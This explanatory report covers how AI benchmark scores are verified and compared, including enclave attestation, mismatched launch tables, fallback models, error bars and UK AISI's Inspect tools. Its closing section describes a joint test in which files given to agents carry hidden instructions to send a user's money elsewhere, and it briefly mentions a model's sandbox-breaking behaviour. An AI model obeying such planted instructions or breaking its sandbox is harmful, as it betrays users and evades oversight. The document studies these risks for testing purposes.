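| Leaderboard | The result links to the benchmark's dataset. |
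| Source | The result links to logs or another outside source. |

Only the first badge requires a controlled run. Results with the other badges may include very little detail, because a submission needs only the benchmark name, the task name and the score. Notes about the setup, such as whether the model had tools, are optional.

The token behind a verified badge on Hugging Face is good evidence that a specific piece of software ran on the platform and produced the score, which rules out an invented score or a typing error. Hugging Face's claim in its launch post that the badges "prove that the results can be reproduced" is a bit strong, because the token doesn't show that a second run would give a similar score. It also doesn't show how many runs the submitter made before choosing this one, or whether the settings suited the model. If the job calls a model on another company's servers, that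 company still controls which model answers.

The system also gives developers some control over criticism. Hugging Face says that if a community score is disputed, the model's author can close the proposal, which removes the score from the page. This is a reasonable defence against bad submissions, but it also lets authors remove accurate results they dislike.

The word "verified" has another meaning on Evaluation Cards, the website that Reuel and colleagues built to collect benchmark records. Its *Get a verified checkmark* offers the mark to organisations that submit data through their official Hugging Face account. The mark confirms who submitted the data, so a developer could get it for a score that no outsider has checked.

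### Proof from secure hardware

Secure hardware can prove that a score belongs to one exact set of weights, which none of the methods above can do, without anyone having to hand over the model. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software the enclave is running.

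Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model whose developer does not trust the auditor, and vice versa. They identify every file by its digest, or fingerprint. The protocol works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts up with publicly available software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation containing a digest of the software and the public key.
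3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the digest with the one they expect. The developer then encrypts the model's weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts the material, runs the test and calculates a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a second attestation, which ties the score to digests of the weights, the code and the questions. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
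6. When a customer uses the model later, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their digest does not match the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model and its score.

The last step deals with the Llama 4 problem, because a score for one variant would not match the digest of another. If every test went into the log, readers could also see how many variants a developer had tried.

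Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested it with a small version of Llama 3.1. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs these models, so it was slow and expensive. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the ratio at 21.7, but by their own figures that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave.

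Limited memory also required storing the model's numbers at lower precision. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the same model at higher precision on a GPU scored 58.9%, partly because it could also take in more text. The protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but the certified score applies only to the compressed model.

GPUs with built-in enclaves have since removed much of the overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of less than 5%. Google DeepMind announced a trial that used one of these chips in August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the trial's software, reports in *PySyft used for first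 double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither institute could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

In this design, the developer and the evaluator must also approve each other's code before the enclave runs it. The developer can hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets, but the hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can hide parts of its method under the same rule.

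The trial did not fully meet this standard, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing all of Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. There was also one layer of the system software that outsiders could not rebuild to check that it matched its published source. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation, so outsiders still had to place a lot of trust in the company whose model was being tested. Trask and colleagues give no benchmark score, so the trial is evidence that two organisations can keep their secrets during a test, but it is not yet an example of an outsider confirming a published result.

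Human approval takes longer than the computing. OpenMined tried an earlier version in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. Legal agreements and code review were still the main obstacles in 2026. US CAISI has since agreed to do joint research on such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

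Model size is another obstacle. The 2026 trial used a single GPU and a lightweight model, while the largest models need many GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues leave this to future work. Agent benchmarks would be even harder, since an enclave protects its contents partly by restricting outside connections, and many agents need the internet.

A developer could also avoid special hardware by using a cryptographic proof, which lets others confirm a calculation without seeing the private data that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this to benchmarks. The proof shows that the developer has a set of weights that gets the stated score, but not that customers are using those weights, so the model's answers must come with a separate check of the weights' digest. The proof also reveals the model's general design. Schnabl and colleagues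 say that such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves, which makes them impractical for the largest models for now.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a more recent design with a similar name, applies the digest check to a model in everyday use. Customers can inspect the server's open-source code, which calculates the digest of the private weights it has loaded. A certificate then links the digest to a benchmark score. Customers don't need to see the weights, but they must trust the hardware that reports which code is running.

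Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it is not colluding with the cloud company. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. However, a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the weights and questions.

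Even a perfect attestation shows only that certain code, given certain weights and questions, produced a certain score. If a faulty grader produces a wrong score, the chip will still sign it.

### The five methods compared

A rerun is the most useful check for learning how a model will perform for ordinary customers. Hidden questions are better for detecting contamination, and secure hardware is better for confirming which model produced a score. A published result may need more than one of these checks.

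| Method | What it checks | Who must be trusted | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rerun | How the model on sale performs under the tester's settings | The tester, and the provider to serve everyone the same model | Price of access; about $16 to $32 per test for three leading models at Vals AI | Why the score differs from the developer's |
| Owner's held-out test | Performance on tasks that the developer should not have seen | The benchmark's owner, and the provider to keep no data | Up to $10,000 per run under ARC Prize's policy | That no tasks have leaked; outsiders cannot repeat it |
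| Code and transcripts with each entry | How the entrant got the score, and whether the code still produces it | The entrant, unless somebody reruns the code | Little to read; up to $10,000 to rerun at ARC Prize | Which closed model answered, or how many attempts the entrant discarded |
| Controlled run on a platform | That stated software produced the score on the platform | The platform, and any outside company serving the model | Computing time for one run | That the settings were suitable, or that another run would agree |
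| Secure hardware | That stated weights, code and questions produced the score | The chip's manufacturer and the cloud company | Little extra computing on recent GPUs, but a lot of legal work and code review | That the test is a good one; trials have used only small models |

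## Why are scores from different labs hard to compare?

Two scores can both be genuine and still not be comparable. Readers meet this problem most often in launch tables, which developers publish with a new model to compare it with its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, compares Astra with five other models in 40 rows. The footnotes describe several cases in which the models in a row were not all given the same test, which is easy to miss when reading across the table.

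### Where the rivals' figures came from

The rivals in these six rows are all Claude models made by Anthropic:

| Benchmark | Astra | Rival | Source of the rival's figure | Stated difference in setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | Opus 5, 70.2% | The benchmark's authors ran it for the official leaderboard | None |
| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | 95.9% | Fable 5.1, 84.3% | Anthropic's system card describes the setup | Three changes to the test for Claude models |
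| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | Fable 5.1, 58.1% | OpenAI ran it | Opus 5 answered when Fable refused |
| ExploitGym (attacking software) | 42.4% | Fable 5.1, 30.4% | A version with fewer safeguards, called Mythos | No six-hour limit for Astra |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | Fable 5, 53.5% | Not stated | Extra instructions for Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Opus 5, 30.2% | Not stated | OpenAI's own harness for Astra |

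The OSWorld comparison is the most reliable of the six, because people outside both companies produced the Claude figure under the benchmark's official settings. On HealthBench, OpenAI followed the benchmark's intended procedure, which uses OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 as the grader. If GPT-5.4 gives higher scores to answers written in the style of OpenAI's models, the comparison favours Astra, but readers can't check this from the table.

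For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". These qualities are close to those that earn points on the benchmark. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test, and that its coding agent, Codex, gives the model a similar message. Astra still scored slightly lower than Fable 5.

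The test setup can also lower the score of a developer's own older model. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, the table lists Astra at 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol repeatedly hit the benchmark's 300-turn limit and scored 11.5% in a similar run that hit fewer limits. Using that score, Astra's result is about 3.4 times Sol's instead of about seven times.

OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. Some of that score is luck, as it is when a lab picks the best of several prompts or variants, and a model that ran at more levels benefits more. The table does not show how many levels each model ran at.

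Empty cells also make models harder to compare. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a figure in only eight of the 40 rows. Anthropic's Fable models have no scores on three biology and chemistry tests because, OpenAI says, they refuse most of the questions. A count of the rows each model wins therefore depends on which rows the developer publishing the table chose and which cells it could fill.

### When another model answers

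Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when those safeguards block a request, an older model replies instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). A score published under Fable's name can therefore include answers from another model.

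Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much this can matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the command-line benchmark, a fallback model helped with 23 of the 267 tasks that Vals AI counted. The score was 85.02% with those tasks included and 79.03% with all of them counted as failures. Working back from the percentages, 16 of the 23 succeeded. That gives a third possible score:

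| Treatment of tasks that used a fallback | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the result, whichever model produced it | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| Count them all as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Leave them out | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

The first result is the performance customers get from Fable. The second is a lower bound on Fable's ability, because the model might have solved some of the blocked tasks without the safeguards. The third overstates Fable's ability if the blocked tasks were harder than the rest.

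OpenAI avoided the problem on ExploitGym by using Mythos's score, but most customers can't use Mythos. Scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 can differ noticeably. R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% and Fable 5 at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and attributes the gap to fallbacks. In extreme cases, the named model may contribute little to the result. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 had a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a coding test, and that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model.

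### "High" is not a unit

Developers name their own levels of reasoning effort, so "high" at one company may not mean the same amount of work as "high" at another. Launch tables also sometimes compare results from differently named levels. Anthropic's November table lists FrontierCode 2.0 scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Fable ran at xhigh effort and Carbon at medium. Carbon might have scored more at a higher setting. On CyScenarioBench, another test in the same table, the companies used different tasks.

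OpenAI's comparison eight days later also had mismatches. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. Astra ran at the xhigh setting and Fable at max. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had left out nine that used a fallback model.

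The nine missing tasks cannot account for the new Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable. They make up 7.4% of the test, so full marks on all of them would close the gap only if Fable had scored below about 25% on the rest. The previous Astra scored 59.3% in OpenAI's September table and the new one scored 5.2 points higher, at 64.5%, so Fable scored about 59%.

OpenAI's cost claim is weaker. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at the max setting and $6.72 at high, and that it scored lower at max than at xhigh. If the same is true on Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI compared its model with a very expensive Fable setting that may not have been the highest-scoring one.

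It is better to publish the whole range of settings with their costs. Artificial Analysis did this for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index:

| Reasoning effort | Astra: index | Astra: cost per task | Fable 5.1 with fallback: index | Fable 5.1 with fallback: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 46 | $0.82 | 47 | $2.37 |
| medium | 50 | $1.54 | 49 | $2.98 |
| high | 51 | $1.73 | 51 | $3.91 |
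| xhigh | 52 | $2.31 | 53 | $5.98 |
| max | 53 | $3.26 | 53 | $7.63 |

Astra and Fable score within a point of each other when their settings have the same label, such as "low" or "max". But Astra is well ahead at equal cost, scoring 52 points to Fable's 47 at about $2.35 per task. Someone who wanted to favor Fable could compare Fable at max with Astra at low and truthfully report a seven-point lead.

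### How close can two sources be?

Scores from separate sources are sometimes close. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra, and Artificial Analysis measured 60%. The difference is about four of the 198 trials in Artificial Analysis's method.

Anthropic's own figures for its models allow more comparisons. Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) reports them for Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Vellum, a software company, for Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific work:

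| Benchmark | Model | OpenAI's table | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5 | 44.5% | 42.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Opus 5 | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5 | 21.4% | 24.7% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Figures that match to the decimal probably come from a single source rather than from two separate measurements. Opus 5's 30.0% also appears on the public leaderboard, which suggests that OpenAI took it from there. There is no sign that OpenAI picked the lowest available figures for its rival, since two of the three figures that differ are higher in OpenAI's table.

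Small differences can still change how models rank. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Fable 5 by one point in OpenAI's table and loses by 2.3 points in Anthropic's. Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on this test, so neither table can establish which is better. Both tables show a much larger difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 scoring about twice as high, and they do support that claim.

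Astra's score on Terminal-Bench-Science rose from 64.6% in OpenAI's September table to 68.1% in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which covers Anthropic's November launch. The article does not explain the change.

### Full marks and part marks

Two scores on the same benchmark may also use different scoring rules. OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. The 20.6% in the paper that introduced the benchmark counts only tasks completed in full. Much of the gap could therefore come from the scoring rule rather than a difference in ability. OpenAI's figure also covers only a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

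No formula converts between partial-credit and full-completion scores. If every task in a benchmark has four equal steps, a model that completes three steps of each task scores 75% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. A second model that finishes half of the tasks and makes no progress on the others scores 50% under both rules, so which model ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress on long tasks, but full completion is closer to what matters to a user who can't finish the job alone.

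A reversal like this has occurred with real models on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.2 by 1,800 to 1,785 in ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, although Fable met the written requirements more often.

### Errors and new versions

Errors in a benchmark can distort comparisons even when everyone uses the same setup. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the tasks were in leading models' training data, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

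OpenAI chose to review tasks where faults were likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and any faults in the other 362 would add to that. To score well above 84%, a model would have to pass some of the flawed tests, perhaps by luck or by reproducing the original fix from its training data. Small differences between leading models at that level may have little to do with programming skill.

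OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and found faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. Because the audit covered the whole public set rather than a selection of suspicious cases, the 30% is a direct estimate for that set. The two audits' percentages therefore cannot be used to judge which benchmark is worse.

Epoch AI made an even larger correction to FrontierMath in June 2026, addressing errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. Evaluators can regrade old answers if only the answer key has changed, but not if the question has. Scores from before and after June are therefore not comparable unless someone has rerun or regraded the older ones.

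The number of problems behind a score can also change without a label. In OpenAI's table, the Tier 4 scores for Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2%. These match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41 problems, not 43. Perhaps the scores exclude two public problems. If the total is 41, Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 is a difference of four problems.

Benchmark owners also replace tasks simply to make a test harder. Astra scored 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main in September and 42.8% on version 2.0 in November, and nobody should conclude that it had got worse at programming. Combined indices change in the same way. These are scores for unchanged models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

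| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, in OpenAI's launch table | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Later September version | 53 | 53 |

Astra's score fell by eight points and Fable's by almost 13, so Fable's clear lead became a tie. By November, Astra was back up to about 57 on version 5.0.1, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points higher on the same version. Comparing that 62 with the 61.2 in the September launch table would hide most of the improvement.

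### How large a gap could be chance?

Even with matching setups and a sound benchmark, a test contains only a sample of the questions it might have asked. For a score *p* on *n* unrelated questions, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between such samples, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 90%. The AAIMES Network's post gives a range of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula, another way to calculate the interval that works better for scores near 0% or 100%.

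The formula is too optimistic if questions are related. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, each about a different document. A model that misunderstands a document may get all five wrong, so the test contains less information than 100 separate questions would. To correct for this, the evaluator first adds up the deviations from the average score within each group, then squares these totals:

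SE = (1/n) × √( sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)² )

When each group has *m* questions, the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores on two questions in the same group. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.73, which raises the standard error from 3.8 to 6.5 points, the same as for a test of 33 independent questions.

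Results from repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. A score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with three attempts per task, has a standard error of about 3.5 points if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 6.1 points if all three attempts always have the same result. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table is 2.1 points, which is smaller than either standard error.

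Now suppose a second model answers 87 of the same 100 questions correctly. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√( (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 100 ) = 5.0 points

The 95% interval for the four-point lead then runs from about −6 to +14.

But both models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones easy or hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions on which they differ. If there are ten of these, the second model must have won seven and lost three. The standard error becomes

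√( (0.10 − 0.04²) / 100 ) = 3.1 points

and the interval narrows to about −2 to +10. It still includes zero, so the lead could be chance, but the paired method would need far fewer questions to settle the matter. If the same pattern continued, a four-point lead would clear the 95% interval with about 240 questions, compared with about 610 for the independent method.

This approximation fails when the models disagree on very few questions. If the second model got the same 83 right plus four more, the formula would give an interval of +0.2 to +7.8, which seems to rule out a tie. But if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would still favor the same model one time in eight. With so few disagreements, evaluators should calculate that probability directly.

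A paired comparison requires each model's score on every question, but launch tables give only totals. This is one reason to publish the results for each question, even if the questions have to stay secret. A long table is also likely to contain some false alarms. If two equally good models took 40 unrelated tests, about two of the differences would fall outside the 95% range by chance.

### One number from many tests

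Combining many benchmarks averages out some of this noise. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index weights four categories equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the index, so a ten-point gain there raises the index by one point. The method is easy to follow, but it requires running every model on every test, and the weights reflect a judgement about what matters.

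Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can compare models that took different tests. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. In an invented example where both slopes are 1, model A scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, so the hard test is two units more difficult. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is two units above A's. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy test.

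Any problem with the input scores also affects the index. If a better harness lifts B's result from 50% to 62%, B's lead over A grows from 2 units to about 2.5, and the calculation attributes the gain to the model. A faulty answer key makes a benchmark look harder than it is. Epoch AI also says it has less detailed insight into the scores it takes from outside leaderboards.

Averaging over many benchmarks tends to cancel out errors that differ from test to test, but it won't remove the bias introduced by a developer that always reports its models at their most favourable settings. On saturated tests, where scores are near 100%, a single extra right answer implies a large step in capability. A single number also cannot show that a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at office work.

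### A common setup or each developer's best?

One response to these problems is to run every model the same way, as Epoch AI does for the benchmarks it administers itself, so that differences in scores are more likely to reflect the models. But a shared setup may still favor a model whose developer trained it on similar tools, and Epoch AI warns that its results may not carry over to other conditions.

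Letting each developer choose its best setup gives a better picture of what a product can do. But differences in tuning then affect the comparison, especially if a rival's score comes from an old table or a quick run through a public interface.

On its launch page, OpenAI used its own harness for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. For a test of unsafe behaviour while using a computer, it ran all the models in a generic harness "for a fair comparison" and left out protections that normally come with its products. The rates of bad outcomes were 2.4% for Astra, 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI then reported a second set of results for its own models with an automatic reviewer switched on, and Sol's rate fell to 4.3%. It gave no second figure for Fable, so readers cannot tell from the table whether Sol with its protections is safer than Fable with Anthropic's.

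Reporting scores from both setups for every model would fill that gap. Readers could rank models by the common score, and buyers could use the best score, with its cost, to judge what each product can do. A large difference between the two would be a sign that the result depends heavily on the surrounding software. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that reporting both is feasible.

The main drawback of testing each model with both a common setup and the developer's best one is that it roughly doubles the cost, and some of these tests already cost tens of thousands of dollars per model. Developers have the strongest interest in showing their best setup, so they could pay for that run themselves and leave independent testers to pay for the common one.

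## What has the UK AI Security Institute built and tested with others?

Independent testers need common software to run every model under a common setup. In May 2024, AISI released its own, Inspect, for anyone to use. In AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the institute's chair argued that AI needs coordination across borders and institutions, and that open-source software can help achieve it. AISI has since published more of its tools and run joint tests with government institutes in other countries.

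### How Inspect makes a run repeatable

An evaluation in Inspect is a short program with named parts. The introductory example in UK AISI's documentation for the software, *Inspect*, tests whether a model can track what other people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to predict where she will look for it.

The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers. The solver is the set of steps between a question and the final answer. In this example, those steps are an instruction to reason step by step, the model's answer, and a round of self-criticism. The scorer compares the final answer with the correct one, here by asking a model to judge. The task definition joins these parts in about a dozen lines of code. To test another company's model, a user runs the same file and changes only the model's name in the command.

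Tests of agents also need an isolated environment, or sandbox. Inspect can run a model's code in Docker and Kubernetes, which are common container systems, and in several other sandboxes. According to UK AISI, it can also run ready-made agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so an evaluator can test a commercial harness without rewriting it. Inspect logs every run, and a viewer shows the result for each question. Someone who has the task file, the environment and the log can see most of the configuration, and can regrade or rerun the test.

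Inspect now has many users outside AISI. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* names Apollo Research, an AI safety group that dropped its in-house software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, which has built its own cloud platform on it. Other government institutions also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to its code. Epoch AI and Hugging Face's verified leaderboard runs also rely on it.

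### The choices that shared software leaves open

Two people who start from the same Inspect file can get different scores if, for example, one of them removes the self-criticism step, raises the temperature or allows more attempts.

The example about Hannah has a less obvious problem. Its scorer does not name a grading model, so each model grades its own answers. One model may therefore score higher than another because it grades more leniently, and this is easy to miss because the two commands differ only in the model's name. Naming one grader for every model solves this.

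Shared software does make such differences easier to find, because two evaluators who disagree can compare their files and logs line by line. This is much harder if they have each written their own harness.

### Rebuilding other people's benchmarks

Inspect provides the software for running tests, but someone still has to write each benchmark in its format. Later in 2024, AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a shared repository of ready-made evaluations. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Inspect's creator, Allaire, explained that organisations had been building their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. The first release contained dozens of evaluations, including SWE-bench and Cybench, and users could run each with a single command.

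*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of maintaining the repository, with funding from AISI. Volunteer engineers did much of the work in groups of five to ten, which ran for five weeks under a project manager. Each volunteer planned a benchmark's method and scoring, had the plan reviewed, and then rewrote the benchmark for Inspect. The volunteers checked each other's code in pairs, and someone also read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks.

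The final check was to run a strong model and see whether its score came within 5% of the original result. Larger gaps were fairly common, because the original authors often had not published the temperature or the exact service that supplied the model. Some of the original code also had bugs, which a faithful copy reproduces, while a corrected version may no longer match the published score.

The check was weaker when contributors could not afford to run the full dataset. They ran a random part of it instead, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the questions. Suppose a model scores 60% on a large benchmark and the contributor tests 100 questions. If the 5% tolerance means percentage points, a perfect copy will fail the check by chance about one time in four, and a faulty copy that lowers the true score by five points will pass about half the time. The check can therefore catch gross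 errors, but passing it is poor evidence that two implementations are equivalent. It is even less useful for a hard agent benchmark on which the model fails every task, so the maintainers required contributors to read the logs from those runs for fixable faults.

Abbas and colleagues also give a rule for how often to repeat a test. The evaluator runs 100 random questions ten times each and measures two kinds of variation: how much the score on a single question changes between runs, and how much the questions' average scores differ from each other. With *K* repeats per question, the aim is

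E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

The left side is the average variance within a question, divided by the number of repeats, and the right side is the variance between questions. If these variances are 0.10 and 0.15, for example, five repeats reduce the left side to 0.02. Further repeats reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because most of what remains comes from the choice of questions.

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals, which has grown from about 70 evaluations to more than 200. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* (2026), the page for version 0.30.0 (released on November 23), sets out a stricter policy on contributions. Only pre-approved contributors may submit code. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it, so the maintainers don't have to guess the settings. Outsiders can also add their own evaluations to a register, but the register only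 points to code and documentation that they keep elsewhere, and that code may not have been through the same checks.

UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* collection does not always include the whole of a benchmark it lists. An earlier version included only five of the 16 tasks in a test of situational awareness, and only the English questions from a medical exam test. It also carried a note that the MATH dataset was no longer available after a copyright complaint, so a new user with the right code might still be unable to run that test. Anyone reporting a score from Inspect Evals needs to include the version number and the list of tasks.

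### The Engineering Playbook

A benchmark file does not tell an evaluator how to host a large open-weight model or keep thousands of agents safely apart. UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook on June 18, 2026, to share how its staff handle this kind of work. It has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing and running tests, mainly with Inspect |
| Isolate | Containing untrusted code, with stronger barriers for riskier work |
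| Connect | Managing, auditing and paying for calls to model providers |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers |

Other evaluators can adopt one layer of the design or copy all of it, and AISI links to its code where it exists. The advice on infrastructure may be the most useful part for anyone comparing scores, since memory limits and provider services can both change a result. The playbook describes AISI's general methods, so an outsider who wanted to repeat a particular AISI score would still need the tasks and settings for that run.

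AISI also writes its own benchmarks. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

### The Network and its change of name

Much of AISI's work with other governments goes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), US CAISI founded the network in November 2024. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

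*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) dates the new name to late 2025. In December 2025, US CAISI hosted the members in San Diego for workshops on evaluation practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* links the new name to a narrower focus on the science of measurement. NIST adds an explicitly national aim, saying that US participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The narrower focus may appeal to members partly because they can agree on how to calculate an error bar even when their political goals differ.

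The UK became Network Coordinator for 2026, and AISI said it would lead in turning the San Diego discussions into detailed guidance. The members had already agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but they had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the finished best practice document in July, when the Network met in Seoul. The members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents.

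### The first two joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led a pilot in November 2024. Its report names only those three institutes, so it is hard to tell what the other members did.

The second exercise, in February 2025, mainly tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leads. Singapore ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform, and other institutes judged and analysed the answers in languages their staff knew. The full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu.

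According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, AISI and its partners had learned from these exercises that small changes in method could greatly change the results. They therefore designed the third exercise, which used agents, mainly to study methods.

### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

The Network published the first results of the agent exercise in July 2025. Every member except the US took part. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

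Singapore's half tested two agents, one based on a large closed model (Model A) and the other on a smaller open-weight model (Model B). Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages and used simulated tools, so it could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The remaining tasks were ordinary requests that an agent could handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

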